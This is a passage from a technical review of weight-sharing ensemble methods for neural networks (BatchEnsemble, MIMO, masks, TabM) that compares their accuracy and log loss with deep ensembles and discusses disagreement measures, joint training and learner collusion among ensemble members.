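They set the members' numbers to +1 or −1 at random before training, so the members start far apart. Each member trains on a quarter of every batch of images. To compensate, they trained BatchEnsemble for 375 passes through the data, compared with 250 for a single network. With a ResNet-32 at four times its usual width, the accuracies were:

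| Design | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 95.31 | 78.32 |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | 95.94 | 80.32 |
| Four separate shallower networks | 95.59 | 79.09 |
| Four separate full-size networks | 96.30 | 81.02 |

BatchEnsemble kept 64% of the deep ensemble's gain on CIFAR-10 and 74% on CIFAR-100. It also beat an ensemble of four shallower networks, which together had slightly more weights. But Wen and colleagues shrank those networks by cutting the depth from 32 layers to 14. Wasay and Idreos found that it is usually better to cut the width, so narrower networks would probably have made a stronger ensemble.

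The share kept rose sharply when there were fewer training images:

| Part of CIFAR-10 used for training | One network (%) | BatchEnsemble (%) | Deep ensemble (%) | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.22 | 95.61 | 96.09 | 45% |
| 50% | 92.20 | 92.93 | 93.01 | 90% |
| 20% | 82.32 | 86.08 | 86.17 | 98% |
| 10% | 69.37 | 76.75 | 76.77 | 100% |

Wen and colleagues explain that a network with few examples to fit stays close to its starting weights, so the random signs keep the members different from one another. The share of the deep ensemble's gain in the first row is 45%, compared with 64% in the previous table, but that gain is less than one point in both.

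BatchEnsemble helped less with translation. It lowered the perplexity (a measure based on log loss) of a large English-to-German Transformer from 4.30 to 4.26, but the translations did not score better.

### The 2026 test of BatchEnsemble

Zamyatin and colleagues compared BatchEnsemble with a deep ensemble and with *Monte Carlo dropout*, which keeps dropout on during prediction and averages several predictions. They trained a ResNet-18 for 75 passes through CIFAR-10 and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Each ensemble had four members, and Monte Carlo dropout averaged four predictions.

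| | One network | BatchEnsemble | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (millions) | 11.17 | 11.22 | 11.17 | 44.71 |
| Training time (minutes) | 15 | 61 | 18 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | 94.1 | 93.8 | 93.6 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-10 log loss | 0.237 | 0.230 | 0.210 | 0.152 |
| Share of the log-loss gain kept | 0% | 8% | 32% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10-C accuracy (%) | 55.8 | 54.7 | 57.8 | 57.5 |
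| CIFAR-10-C log loss | 2.545 | 2.357 | 2.054 | 1.682 |
| Share of the log-loss gain kept | 0% | 22% | 57% | 100% |

The CIFAR-10-C images had the most severe corruptions. BatchEnsemble was slightly less accurate than one network on both test sets, and its small improvements in log loss may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap. It took four times as long to train as one network because every member was trained on every image in this experiment. Dropout kept more of the deep ensemble's improvement in log loss and added almost no training time.

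The members gave almost the same predictions. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, their weights were also nearly identical after training. Zamyatin and colleagues point out that BatchEnsemble can reach only a tiny fraction of the weight combinations available to separate networks, because the ratio between two members' weight matrices always has rank one. This limit alone doesn't explain the result, because every design that shares weights has fewer combinations available, and some of those could still give accurate members that differ.

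In another experiment, each member had many more parameters of its own, which changed individual convolution weights instead of whole channels. The members disagreed more, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 93.1% and log loss was 0.231. The change that increased disagreement evidently also made the members themselves worse.

The deep ensemble had four times as many weights as BatchEnsemble, and the test did not include an ensemble of smaller separate networks with 11 million weights in total. It therefore shows how much of a full deep ensemble's gain BatchEnsemble lost, but not whether separate networks would have performed better with the same number of weights.

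### Why the results differ

Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2020 results largely to scale, since Wen and colleagues used wider and deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 passes instead of 75. They suggest that much of the reported gain came from the larger networks' capacity. However, the single network in the 2020 comparison had the same width and depth as BatchEnsemble, so capacity alone can't explain why BatchEnsemble beat it. Capacity could still matter indirectly if a larger network has more room for members that differ.

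Two other groups tested BatchEnsemble as a baseline for their own designs: Havasi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, and Zhang, Gao and Sabuncu (2021), in *Ex uno plures*. Their deep ensembles had four and five members respectively. BatchEnsemble's shares of the gain were:

| Test | Network and dataset | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
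| Havasi and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 33% | 36% |
| Havasi and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 59% | 65% |
| Havasi and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 43% | −2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 77% |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 35% | 64% |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | −39% | −29% |
| Zamyatin and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −27% | 8% |

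Zhang and colleagues got a large gain from BatchEnsemble with the same design and dataset as the 2026 test, so network size can't be the whole explanation. Part of the difference is that their single networks had a higher log loss, 0.296 compared with 0.237 in the 2026 test, which left more room for improvement.

The starting values may also matter. Zamyatin and colleagues drew each member's numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, instead of using random signs. This makes the members much more alike at the start of training. The expected cosine similarity between two members' weights, which is 1 for weights in the same proportions and 0 for unrelated ones, is then about 1/1.25² = 0.64, compared with 0 for random signs. Zamyatin and colleagues did not test random signs, so it is unclear how much of the poor result comes from this choice.

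### Several images through one network

Havasi and colleagues separate the members differently. Their design, *MIMO* (multi-input multi-output), changes only the first and last layers of a network. With three members, the first layer takes three images at once, stacked into nine colour channels, and the last layer makes three predictions. This adds about 1% to the number of weights in a WideResNet-28-10.

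During training, the network receives three unrelated images, and each output has to predict the label of its own image. To classify a new image, the network receives three copies of it and averages the three outputs. Unlike in BatchEnsemble, all members predict in a single run through the network.

Training on unrelated images keeps the members separate. Features of the first image don't help label the second, so training removes most of the connections between them. Havasi and colleagues checked this by holding one image fixed, changing the others, and measuring how much each of the network's 8,190 units responded. Almost every unit responded to only one of the images. Training had therefore divided the network into subnetworks, although nothing specified which unit should belong to which member. When they instead gave one ordinary image to a network with three outputs, the outputs were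 nearly identical.

This division also limits the number of members. If three members each take a third of the units in every layer, each has about a ninth of the weights between layers, because connections between different members' units are useless. MIMO then has the same disadvantage as cutting a layer into groups without widening it. Havasi and colleagues expected three or four members to fit because earlier research had shown that one can remove 70–80% of a network's connections without harming its accuracy.

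In tests of MIMO with a WideResNet-28-10, individual members got slightly worse as more were added, and the ensemble did best with two to four. The best accuracy came with fewer members than the best log loss. Stronger regularisation hurt MIMO more than it hurt an ordinary network, especially when MIMO had many members, which also suggests that the members were competing for capacity.

On CIFAR-100, Havasi and colleagues included a baseline of four separate half-width networks, which together have about as many weights as one full-size network. Most papers in this literature lack such a baseline.

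| Design | Accuracy (%) | Log loss | Log loss on corrupted images | Prediction time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 79.8 | 0.875 | 2.700 | 0.63 |
| MIMO, three members | 82.0 | 0.690 | 2.284 | 0.64 |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | 81.5 | 0.740 | 2.490 | 2.55 |
| Four separate half-width networks | 81.5 | 0.694 | 2.190 | 0.82 |
| Four separate full-size networks | 82.7 | 0.666 | 2.270 | 2.54 |

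MIMO kept 76% of the deep ensemble's accuracy gain and 89% of its log-loss gain. The half-width networks kept 59% and 87%, so they came close to MIMO without sharing any weights. They were as accurate as BatchEnsemble, had a lower log loss and made predictions three times as fast. On corrupted images, they had a lower log loss than the full-size deep ensemble. These log losses were measured without temperature scaling, which would probably have reduced the differences, since the single network was much more overconfident than MIMO or the half-width networks.

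BatchEnsemble took as long to make a prediction as four full-size networks, although Wen and colleagues had reported a threefold speed-up. Both results are possible because running the members together saves time only if the processor would otherwise be partly idle.

MIMO adds almost no computation to prediction but much more to training. Havasi and colleagues repeated every image four times in each batch and trained for 250 passes instead of 200, so training took about as much computation as it does for a deep ensemble.

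A ResNet-50 did not have enough capacity for even two independent members on ImageNet. Havasi and colleagues therefore gave both inputs the same image in 60% of the training cases, so that the members could share some features. With this change, accuracy rose from 76.1% to 77.5%, the same as for a deep ensemble of four. It is doubtful that MIMO keeps all of the deep ensemble's gain, however, because it trained for 150 passes over the data and the ensemble's members for only 90. A TreeNet with two branches, also trained for 150 passes, reached 78.1%.

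Zhang and colleagues also found that MIMO needs spare capacity. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, two members worked best, and MIMO kept only 22% of the accuracy gain. With a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images, MIMO's accuracy was 54.0%, compared with 56.3% for a single network.

*MixMo* (Ramé, Sun and Cord, 2021) changes how MIMO combines its input images. MIMO's first layer in effect encodes each image separately and adds the results, whereas MixMo pastes a patch of one image's features into the other's. This resembles a common form of data augmentation that also helps ordinary networks, so a fair comparison needs a single network trained with the same kind of augmentation.

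### Masks

A mask is a list of zeros and ones that switches off some of a layer's units. Monte Carlo dropout keeps drawing new masks, so any unit may have to work with any other, and its members tend to be similar. In *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues instead use a few fixed masks, one for each member, with adjustable overlap.

Suppose each mask keeps *M* units, chosen at random from *S* × *M*. Two masks will then have about *M*/*S* units in common, and between them they use 2*M* − *M*/*S*. The overlap as a fraction of all the units they use is

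(*M*/*S*) / (2*M* − *M*/*S*) = 1/(2*S* − 1)

With *S* = 1, all members are the same network. The overlap between members is a third with *S* = 2 and a fifth with *S* = 3. With very large *S*, the members share almost nothing, as in a deep ensemble. Durasov and colleagues also show that as the number of masks grows without limit, the method becomes Monte Carlo dropout with a fraction 1 − 1/*S* of the units switched off.

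If the layer's total width is fixed, less overlap means smaller members. At *S* = 2, each member has half the units and therefore about a quarter of the weights between layers. If the full network is already small, its members may have too few weights to perform well. Hurtik and colleagues applied five masks with *S* = 2 to a ResNet-20, which has only 0.27 million weights. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.2%, compared with 91.7% for the ordinary network.

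Zhang and colleagues went further and gave each weight outside the final layer to exactly one member. All members shared the final layer, which kept its random starting weights throughout. They first trained the whole network, then searched for the 20% of its weights that worked best as a network on their own. After further training, this smaller network became the first member. They repeated the process with the remaining weights until they had five members.

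This divides the weights differently from the thin networks in earlier sections. A thin network with a fifth of the weights has about 45% of the width. Each of these members can keep every unit but has only a fifth of the connections. The results were:

| Design | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 log loss | Tiny ImageNet accuracy (%) | Tiny ImageNet log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 73.0 | 1.28 | 56.3 | 2.18 |
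| Monte Carlo dropout, 30 predictions | 73.3 | 1.11 | 56.3 | 1.96 |
| Masksembles, five members | 73.7 | 1.00 | 50.1 | 2.07 |
| Five members without overlap | 77.7 | 0.86 | 63.2 | 1.55 |
| Five separate full-size networks | 76.7 | 0.92 | 61.4 | 1.73 |

The members without overlap achieved 127% of the deep ensemble's accuracy gain on CIFAR-100 and 135% on Tiny ImageNet, with about a fifth of its weights. On CUB-200, a small collection of bird photographs, they reached 61.4% accuracy, compared with 55.6% for the deep ensemble and 50.1% for a single network.

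The training method probably accounts for part of this. Zhang and colleagues note that removing connections and fixing the final layer both act as regularisation. The networks in the deep ensemble had neither and may have been overfitting. The single ResNet-18 scored 73.0% on CIFAR-100, whereas Laurent and colleagues got 75.1% from the same design and Lee and Lee got 79.1%. A deep ensemble of networks with connections removed in the same way would show how much comes from the regularisation. The method saves storage but not arithmetic, because ordinary processors cannot easily skip scattered missing connections and each member needs its own run.

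### Virtual neural networks

Hurtik and colleagues create members by recombining the parts of two ordinary ResNet-20s. They divide each network into 11 blocks, then fill each position in a member with the block from one of the two networks, chosen at random. This gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible members, and two random members share half their blocks on average. The members have no weights of their own, so adding more of them doesn't increase the number of weights.

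All the paths train together. The loss is the log loss of their average prediction plus 0.15 times the sum of their individual losses. Without the individual losses, training was slow and the results were poor. But when the 0.15 factor was raised above 0.4, accuracy fell by more than ten points.

These are the best CIFAR-10 accuracies from ten runs of each design:

| Design | Weights (millions) | Accuracy (%) | Training time per pass (s) | Prediction time per batch (ms) |
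|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-20 | 0.27 | 91.70 | 18 | 4 |
| Two separate ResNet-20s | 0.54 | 92.76 | 36 | 8 |
| Ten paths through two ResNet-20s | 0.54 | 93.30 | 121 | 28 |
| Twenty paths through two ResNet-20s | 0.54 | 93.40 | 230 | 53 |
| Four separate ResNet-20s | 1.08 | 93.42 | 72 | 15 |
| One ResNet-164 | 2.61 | 91.58 | 125 | 27 |

The twenty paths beat two separate networks by 0.64 points with the same number of weights, and matched four networks, which had twice as many weights. But they took more than six times as long to train as the two networks and three times as long as the four. In 230 seconds, one could train 12 separate ResNet-20s for one pass each. The design therefore makes sense only where storage is scarce and computation is plentiful. Most of the benefit came from the first ten paths, since going from ten to twenty added only 0.1 points.

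The best-of-ten reporting makes small differences unreliable, including the near-tie with four networks, but probably doesn't explain the whole lead over two networks. The comparison with larger networks is much weaker evidence. The ResNet-164 did slightly worse than the ResNet-20 despite having almost ten times as many weights, which suggests that the training settings did not suit it.

The lead over two separate networks was largest where the single network was worst:

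| Network on CIFAR-10 | One network (%) | Two separate networks (%) | Paths through two networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 small | 70.26 | 73.28 | 80.46 (20 paths) |
| ConvNeXt atto | 78.59 | 79.90 | 83.61 (20 paths) |
| ResNet-20 | 91.70 | 92.76 | 93.40 (20 paths) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 94.97 | 95.54 | 95.72 (10 paths) |

The EfficientNet result comes from a single run, so a lead of 0.18 points could easily be chance. The ten-point gain for MobileNetV3 may mean that training on many paths at once corrected a poor training procedure. This would be useful in practice, but it differs from the gain from averaging good members.

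On ImageNet, ten paths through two EfficientNet-B2s reached 68.7% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for one network. Hurtik and colleagues did not train a deep ensemble on ImageNet, so the share of a deep ensemble's gain that the paths keep is unknown.

They also argue that the design should make networks more robust. A shared block has to work with slightly different features from each path, which is much like training it on distorted inputs. They suggest that this protects against noise and against images altered to cause mistakes, but they did not test either. Their nearest test used a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have very few training images, so the classes are less balanced in training than in testing. Twenty paths through two ResNet-20s reached 40.7% accuracy, compared with 39.5% for two separate networks and 41.3% for four.

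### Tabular data

Weight sharing has had its best results on tabular data, such as records of houses or insurance policies. Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko (2024), in *TabM*, built ensembles of 32 small networks made only of dense layers, and compared them on 46 datasets. Half of the datasets had 12,000 training rows or fewer. On average, each step in this list improved the results:

1. They trained 32 networks separately, with settings tuned for one network.
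2. They trained the same 32 networks side by side, with the settings and stopping point chosen for the ensemble.
3. They replaced the separate weights with a BatchEnsemble.
4. They kept only the numbers that multiply the inputs of the first layer, and removed all the members' other numbers.
5. They restored the other numbers but started them all at 1, so that only the first set was random. This is TabM.

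The first two ensembles have the same design, so the improvement between them comes only from tuning and stopping the ensemble as a whole. This supports the earlier point that a deep ensemble can do better than it does with settings chosen for one network. The improvement from the second ensemble to the third is more surprising, because the members now share weights. Gorishniy and colleagues conclude that sharing acts as regularisation. TabM kept more than 100% of the deep ensemble's gain, even when the separate networks were tuned as a group.

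The fourth and fifth steps show that most of the members' private numbers don't need to start random. The ones applied to the first layer's inputs matter most, because they give each member a different version of the data before the network combines any columns. Results got worse when Gorishniy and colleagues removed only these.

Even the best of the 32 members was no better than an ordinary network, and the members overfitted more, but their average generalised much better. Beyond a certain number, adding members reduced performance, and wider and deeper networks could hold more of them. MIMO showed the same pattern on images, but with far fewer members.

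Size doesn't explain TabM's advantage. The tuned TabM models had 1.4 million weights on average, and the tuned single networks had 1.0 million. The single networks varied widely in size from one dataset to another, so the tuning could have chosen larger networks where extra size helped.

Tabular networks may suit weight sharing because they have spare capacity. In the ordinary networks, 29% of the units never became active on a sample of training rows, compared with 14% in a simplified TabM with 32 members. Tabular networks are also small enough to leave much of a modern processor idle, so 32 members take much less than 32 times as long to run as one. An image classifier already uses most of the processor, and one trained on ImageNet may have little capacity left for extra members.

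Scarce data may be another reason, as it was for BatchEnsemble on small parts of CIFAR-10. But TabM also did well on a weather dataset with 13 million rows, with a typical error of 1.409, against 1.484 for an ordinary network and 1.423 for boosted decision trees. That version of TabM also encoded the numerical columns more richly, which probably explains part of its lead over the ordinary network. Richman (2026) found in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* that TabM benefited more from extra data than ordinary networks did when predicting motor insurance claims. Each doubling of the data removed about a quarter of the error that more data could still remove.

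TabPack gives reason to doubt that sharing weights is essential even here, because its members have separate weights and it still matches a tuned TabM. By default it trains 64 networks and keeps at most 32, and the final ensembles had 16 members on average. An ensemble can include earlier versions of a network alongside the current one. Gorishniy and colleagues found that choosing members throughout training worked better than waiting until all the networks had finished.

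Tuning one group of settings for all the networks improved TabPack's average rank only from 1.6 to 1.4 and increased the total running time from 2.4 to 65.5 hours. Much of the success of these tabular ensembles may therefore come from choosing and stopping the members as a group, which works with or without shared weights.

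## Measurements of disagreement: why sharing and joint training cost gain

A single-model ensemble can lose a deep ensemble's gain in two ways. Its members may be worse than an ordinary network, or they may make nearly the same predictions. An ensemble's log loss is its members' mean log loss minus their spread, so

gain over one ordinary network = spread − (members' mean loss − ordinary network's loss)

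Measuring disagreement helps to show which term is responsible and to explain why training the members on their averaged prediction usually makes ensembles of large networks worse.

### Ways to measure disagreement

The *disagreement rate* is the share of test cases on which two members choose different labels. It depends heavily on accuracy, because two members can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) gives a formula for two networks whose mistakes are unrelated. With ten classes, two such networks would disagree on 19% of cases if both were 90% accurate, and on 58% if both were 64% accurate. The paper therefore divides the disagreement rate by the error rate to compare networks of different accuracy.

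*Jensen–Shannon divergence* also accounts for confidence. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of each member's probability for a label divided by the ensemble's, averages over labels weighted by the member's own probabilities, and then averages over all members and test cases. If one member gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.063, although the disagreement rate is zero because both members choose the same label.

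*Cosine similarity* compares the members' weights instead of their predictions. It ranges from 1 for weights in the same proportions to −1 for exact opposites, and it can be very misleading. For example, suppose a network has one input *x* and two hidden units that set negative totals to zero. The first unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, and the second has −1 and −2. A second network has the same two units in the opposite order. The two networks' weights are then (1, −1, 2, −2) and (−1, 1, −2, 2), which have a cosine similarity of −1 even though both networks output 2*x* for every input.

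Trained members can also make similar predictions despite having different weights. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes this problem for small output layers on top of one frozen network. The layers start from different random weights, but they all receive the same features and labels, which can lead them to nearly the same decisions.

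### Separate starts and samples around one solution

Fort and colleagues used these measures to study why deep ensembles work so well. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and ran larger tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They compared networks trained from separate random starts with members that take less compute to produce, either copies saved during one training run or samples taken around one trained solution.

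They took these samples in four ways: moving the weights in random directions, applying dropout, drawing each weight independently from a range based on its recent values in training, and drawing all the weights together along the main directions in which they had recently moved.

Networks trained from separate starts had a cosine similarity close to zero, and every pair differed in its predictions by about the same amount. The samples were sometimes far from the original solution in weight space, but their predictions stayed close to that solution's predictions. At a given accuracy, separate networks disagreed more than the samples did, and the gap was larger for harder tasks and stronger networks.

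The differences were also large on unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues gave photographs of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured the divergence among five members of each kind:

| Source of the five members | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Copies from one training run | 0.153 |
| Main directions of recent movement | 0.087 |
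| Each weight drawn independently | 0.034 |

Gillis and Trappenberg summarise the usual explanation, which is that separate runs end in different low regions of the loss with high barriers between them. But two solutions can be useful members of an ensemble even if a path of low loss connects them. Fort and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that a straight line between two solutions crosses a region of high loss, but that a curved path can avoid it. Accuracy stays nearly constant along the curved path while the predictions change.

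The random starting weights contributed more to disagreement than the random order of the training images, though both mattered. When the learning-rate schedule of a ResNet-18 was restarted within one run, solutions from different cycles disagreed significantly less than separately trained networks did, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

These results give reason to expect less gain from members that share most of their weights, but they don't prove that sharing must fail. Of the designs covered earlier, Fort and colleagues tested only dropout. Zamyatin and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble's members were nearly identical, while MIMO's members became almost separate subnetworks.

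### A loss on the average, and the range between

An ensemble can be trained to minimise either the mean of its members' losses or the loss of their averaged prediction. If the members share no weights, minimising the mean loss amounts to training them separately. Strictly, *joint training* means minimising the loss of the averaged prediction.

The two losses differ by exactly the spread. One can move smoothly between them with a number β:

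loss = (1 − β) × mean of the members' losses + β × loss of the average

The training loss equals the members' mean loss minus β times their spread, where the spread is the mean loss minus the loss of their average prediction. At β = 0 the members train separately, and at β = 1 only the loss of the average prediction matters. Suppose two members give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Their mean log loss is 0.655, and the average probability of 0.6 has a log loss of 0.511, so the spread is 0.144. At β = 0.5 the training loss is 0.583.

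Some single-model ensembles already use a β in this range. The training loss for the virtual neural networks described earlier is the loss of the average plus 0.15 times the sum of the individual losses, which corresponds to β = 0.4 for ten paths and 0.25 for twenty.

When an ensemble is trained jointly on its averaged probabilities, the members that do badly on an example learn less from it than they would if trained separately. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) derives the gradients. Suppose one member gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01. By the paper's formulas, joint training pushes up the weaker member's score for that label only about 1/45 as strongly as separate training does.

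If the network averages the members' scores before converting them to probabilities, every member's scores receive the same gradient during training. That gradient almost disappears once the combined prediction is confidently right, however bad an individual member's prediction is.

### Small members and large members

In *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019) tested the range from separate to joint training, averaging the members' scores. They first divided about 815,000 weights among networks with one hidden layer and trained them to classify small greyscale images of clothing. One network with 1,024 hidden units had an error of 10.2%. An ensemble of 256 networks with four hidden units each had an error of 16.3% after separate training, but 10.3% after nearly joint training (β = 0.95).

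The improvement is large because averaging the scores of 256 networks with four hidden units each gives the same kind of function as one network with 1,024 hidden units, and joint training lets the small networks divide the task as the units of a large network do. When trained separately, each network has to learn the whole task with four units, so all of them make large errors, many of them shared. With 16 networks of 64 units, joint and separate training gave almost the same results.

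The result was different for DenseNets on CIFAR-100:

| CIFAR-100 error (%) | 16 members, 1.7 million weights in total | 8 members, 2.1 million | 4 members, 3.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (separate) | 25.0 | 19.9 | 17.8 |
| β = 0.5 | 23.5 | 20.0 | 18.8 |
| β = 0.9 | 25.9 | 22.4 | 20.3 |
| β = 1 (joint) | 29.6 | 25.7 | 22.1 |

Only the ensemble with the smallest members did better with some joint training, and full joint training was the worst choice for all three ensembles. In another test, with 16 plain convolutional networks of 70,000 to 1.2 million weights each, the best β also fell as the members grew. It was still clearly above zero at 1.2 million weights, whereas separate training (β = 0) was already best for DenseNets with about 260,000 weights each. The number of weights is therefore only a rough guide to which kind of training will work best.

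Webb and colleagues found that during joint training, one large member often becomes accurate while the others perform poorly and their weights stay near their starting values. The member that was ahead after three passes through the data was still ahead at the end, so one can detect the imbalance early.

The coupled ensembles of Dutt and colleagues probably had the same problem. When four branches were trained on their averaged scores, a single branch had a mean error of 74%, compared with 23% when the branches were trained separately. The combined prediction was still about as good as that of one ordinary branch, as one would expect if the ensemble had largely become a single network.

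A very small amount of separate training can prevent members from depending on each other. With 256 tiny networks, β = 0.99 gave the same accuracy as full joint training, but Webb and colleagues could then remove more than half of the networks at random without losing accuracy. After full joint training, removing some of the networks quickly made the predictions worse.

### Learner collusion

Jeffares and colleagues compared separate and joint training on ImageNet, averaging probabilities. Their results included:

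| Members | Trained separately (%) | Trained jointly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five ResNet-18s | 68.1 | 62.7 |
| Three ResNet-34s | 73.1 | 68.9 |
| Three DenseNets | 70.6 | 60.8 |
| Ten half-width ShuffleNets | 61.0 | 53.4 |
| Five SqueezeNets | 56.3 | 42.7 |

Joint training was worse than separate training for all eight designs that Jeffares and colleagues tested. Their table has no results for single networks, so we can't calculate how much of the gain joint training keeps. Their training was also not very strong, since three ResNet-18s reached 71.5% in another study described below. But the differences are large, and they tuned the training settings.

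They explain the failure by *learner collusion*, in which members shift their predictions in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel out. If the correct value is 10, two members that predict 110 and −90 average 10 and have a joint loss of zero, just like two members that both predict 10. Their mean squared error is 10,000, but so is the variance of their predictions. This disagreement is worthless because the members contain no more information than one good network would.

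Jeffares and colleagues looked for signs of collusion in small regression networks trained on four tabular datasets. As β approached 1, the spread rose sharply, often far above the ensemble's squared error. Removing each member's constant offset from the average eliminated about half of the spread without changing the ensemble's predictions. Randomly removing 20%, 40% or 60% of the members did little harm at low β but greatly increased the error near β = 1.

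Their formula for squared error helps explain why the change is so sudden. Training at a given β is equivalent to training each member towards a target that overshoots the correct value to compensate for the ensemble's error. If the correct value is 10 and the ensemble predicts 9, the target is 11 at β = 0.75, 19 at β = 0.99 and unbounded at β = 1.

Jeffares and colleagues argue that collusion lowers the training loss, but that this improvement doesn't carry over to new data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gap between training and test loss was larger after joint training. Collusion doesn't always matter, though. On a dataset of Facebook posts, the spread became very large but the test error hardly changed, apparently because nearly all the useful information was in one column.

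They also tried to prevent collusion by leaving out random members at each training step. This reduced the spread, but it also made the members weaker because each trained on fewer examples. The ensemble was no better.

Two papers from late 2026 question this explanation. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) points out that, for a fixed joint prediction, any increase in spread raises the members' own losses by the same amount. Joint training therefore allows collusion but does not favour it, as the example with 110 and −90 shows. The paper also reports that training on the averaged scores of several trials improved the decoding of speech from brain recordings, so disagreement learned from a joint loss can be useful on new data. However, this method averages over trials rather than networks, and the paper does not explain why joint training works for trials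 but fails for networks.

*Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* (2026) proposes that joint training fails mainly because its loss is hard to optimise. Training on the loss of the average ended with a higher value of that loss, even on the training data, than training on a blend of the two losses. The paper attributes this to the many ways one combined prediction can be divided among the members.

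Earlier results partly support this. For a simplified case, Webb and colleagues calculate that the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the loss is 1/(1 − β), which is 10 at β = 0.9 and 100 at β = 0.99, and high ratios slow gradient descent. Joint training also reduced the training loss more slowly in the CIFAR experiments by Jeffares and colleagues. The SqueezeNets are further evidence, because joint training harmed them most even though they are very small for a task like ImageNet and unlikely to overfit badly. Poor optimisation and poor generalisation probably both contribute.

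Joint training of branches inside one network can help when each branch is far too small for the task, because it turns the branches into one larger model. If each branch can do the task reasonably well alone, training each branch on its own loss usually works better, sometimes with a moderate contribution from the loss of their averaged output.

### Rewarding disagreement

Training can also explicitly reward disagreement. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this with 574 ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. They used four measures of disagreement, varied the strength of the reward, and also tried penalising disagreement. Their small networks were LeNet and an eight-layer ResNet, and the large ones included ResNet-18, DenseNet and WideResNet.

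The table shows how often test accuracy changed by more than two standard errors from that of an ordinary deep ensemble:

| Networks | Change to training | Accuracy fell | No clear change | Accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Reward for disagreement | 14% | 13% | 73% |
| Large | Reward for disagreement | 61% | 29% | 10% |
| Small | Penalty for disagreement | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Large | Penalty for disagreement | 26% | 50% | 24% |

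These percentages depend on the strengths that Abe and colleagues chose to test, and on the measure. A reward based on the variance of the probabilities helped small networks in all 20 cases, while one that compared each member with the rest helped them in 10 of 23 cases and harmed them in 11. However, the contrast between small and large networks appeared with all four measures.

One of the four rewards is identical to the blended loss above. With three ResNet-18s on ImageNet, accuracy was 71.5% at β = 0, 71.1% at β = 0.5 and 70.2% at β = 0.9. A slight penalty for disagreement (β = −0.1) gave 71.4%.

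Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to the large networks' many confident and correct predictions. If three members each give the correct label a probability of 0.99, the ensemble's log loss is 0.01. They can disagree more only if at least one lowers that probability. If one lowers it to 0.60, the loss rises to 0.15. About 55% of a ResNet-50 ensemble's predictions on ImageNet had a confidence above 0.9, and about 95% of those were correct.

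A reward that made members disagree only on their mistakes would avoid this problem, but no one can know during training which future predictions will be wrong. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images where the reward increased disagreement the most. Small networks had the same problem, but they made fewer confident, correct predictions that disagreement could spoil.

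If this explanation is right, rewarding disagreement should do less harm when predictions have no upper limit, because one that is too high can then offset one that is too low. Abe and colleagues tested this by training large networks with squared error instead of log loss. Rewarding disagreement improved 12 of 16 ensembles.

They also formed more than 1,000 ensembles from separately trained networks. At the same average member loss, ensembles of different designs did slightly better than ensembles of one design. But the best ensembles consisted of the best networks, which disagreed little. This is partly unavoidable, because accurate networks make fewer mistakes to disagree about. The result suggests that using better members improves an ensemble more reliably than increasing disagreement does, but it doesn't mean that reducing disagreement would help.

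More recent work tries to control where and how members disagree. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* encourages output layers to differ mainly on inputs unlike the clean training data, where disagreement should spoil fewer correct predictions. In a test on language models, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* trains the members one after another because joint training can collapse. One version bases the reward for disagreement only on the most probable next word, because a reward based on the whole distribution might lead models to change that distribution in useless ways.

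*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that ordinary regularisation, such as weight decay and early stopping, improves individual networks but may also make them more alike. Choosing these settings for the ensemble as a whole allows more disagreement only where it improves the combined prediction, so it is probably safer than rewarding disagreement directly.

### Judging a method by its disagreement

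Very low disagreement between members is enough to explain a missing gain. High disagreement is much harder to interpret, because it can come from useful differences, collusion or bad members.

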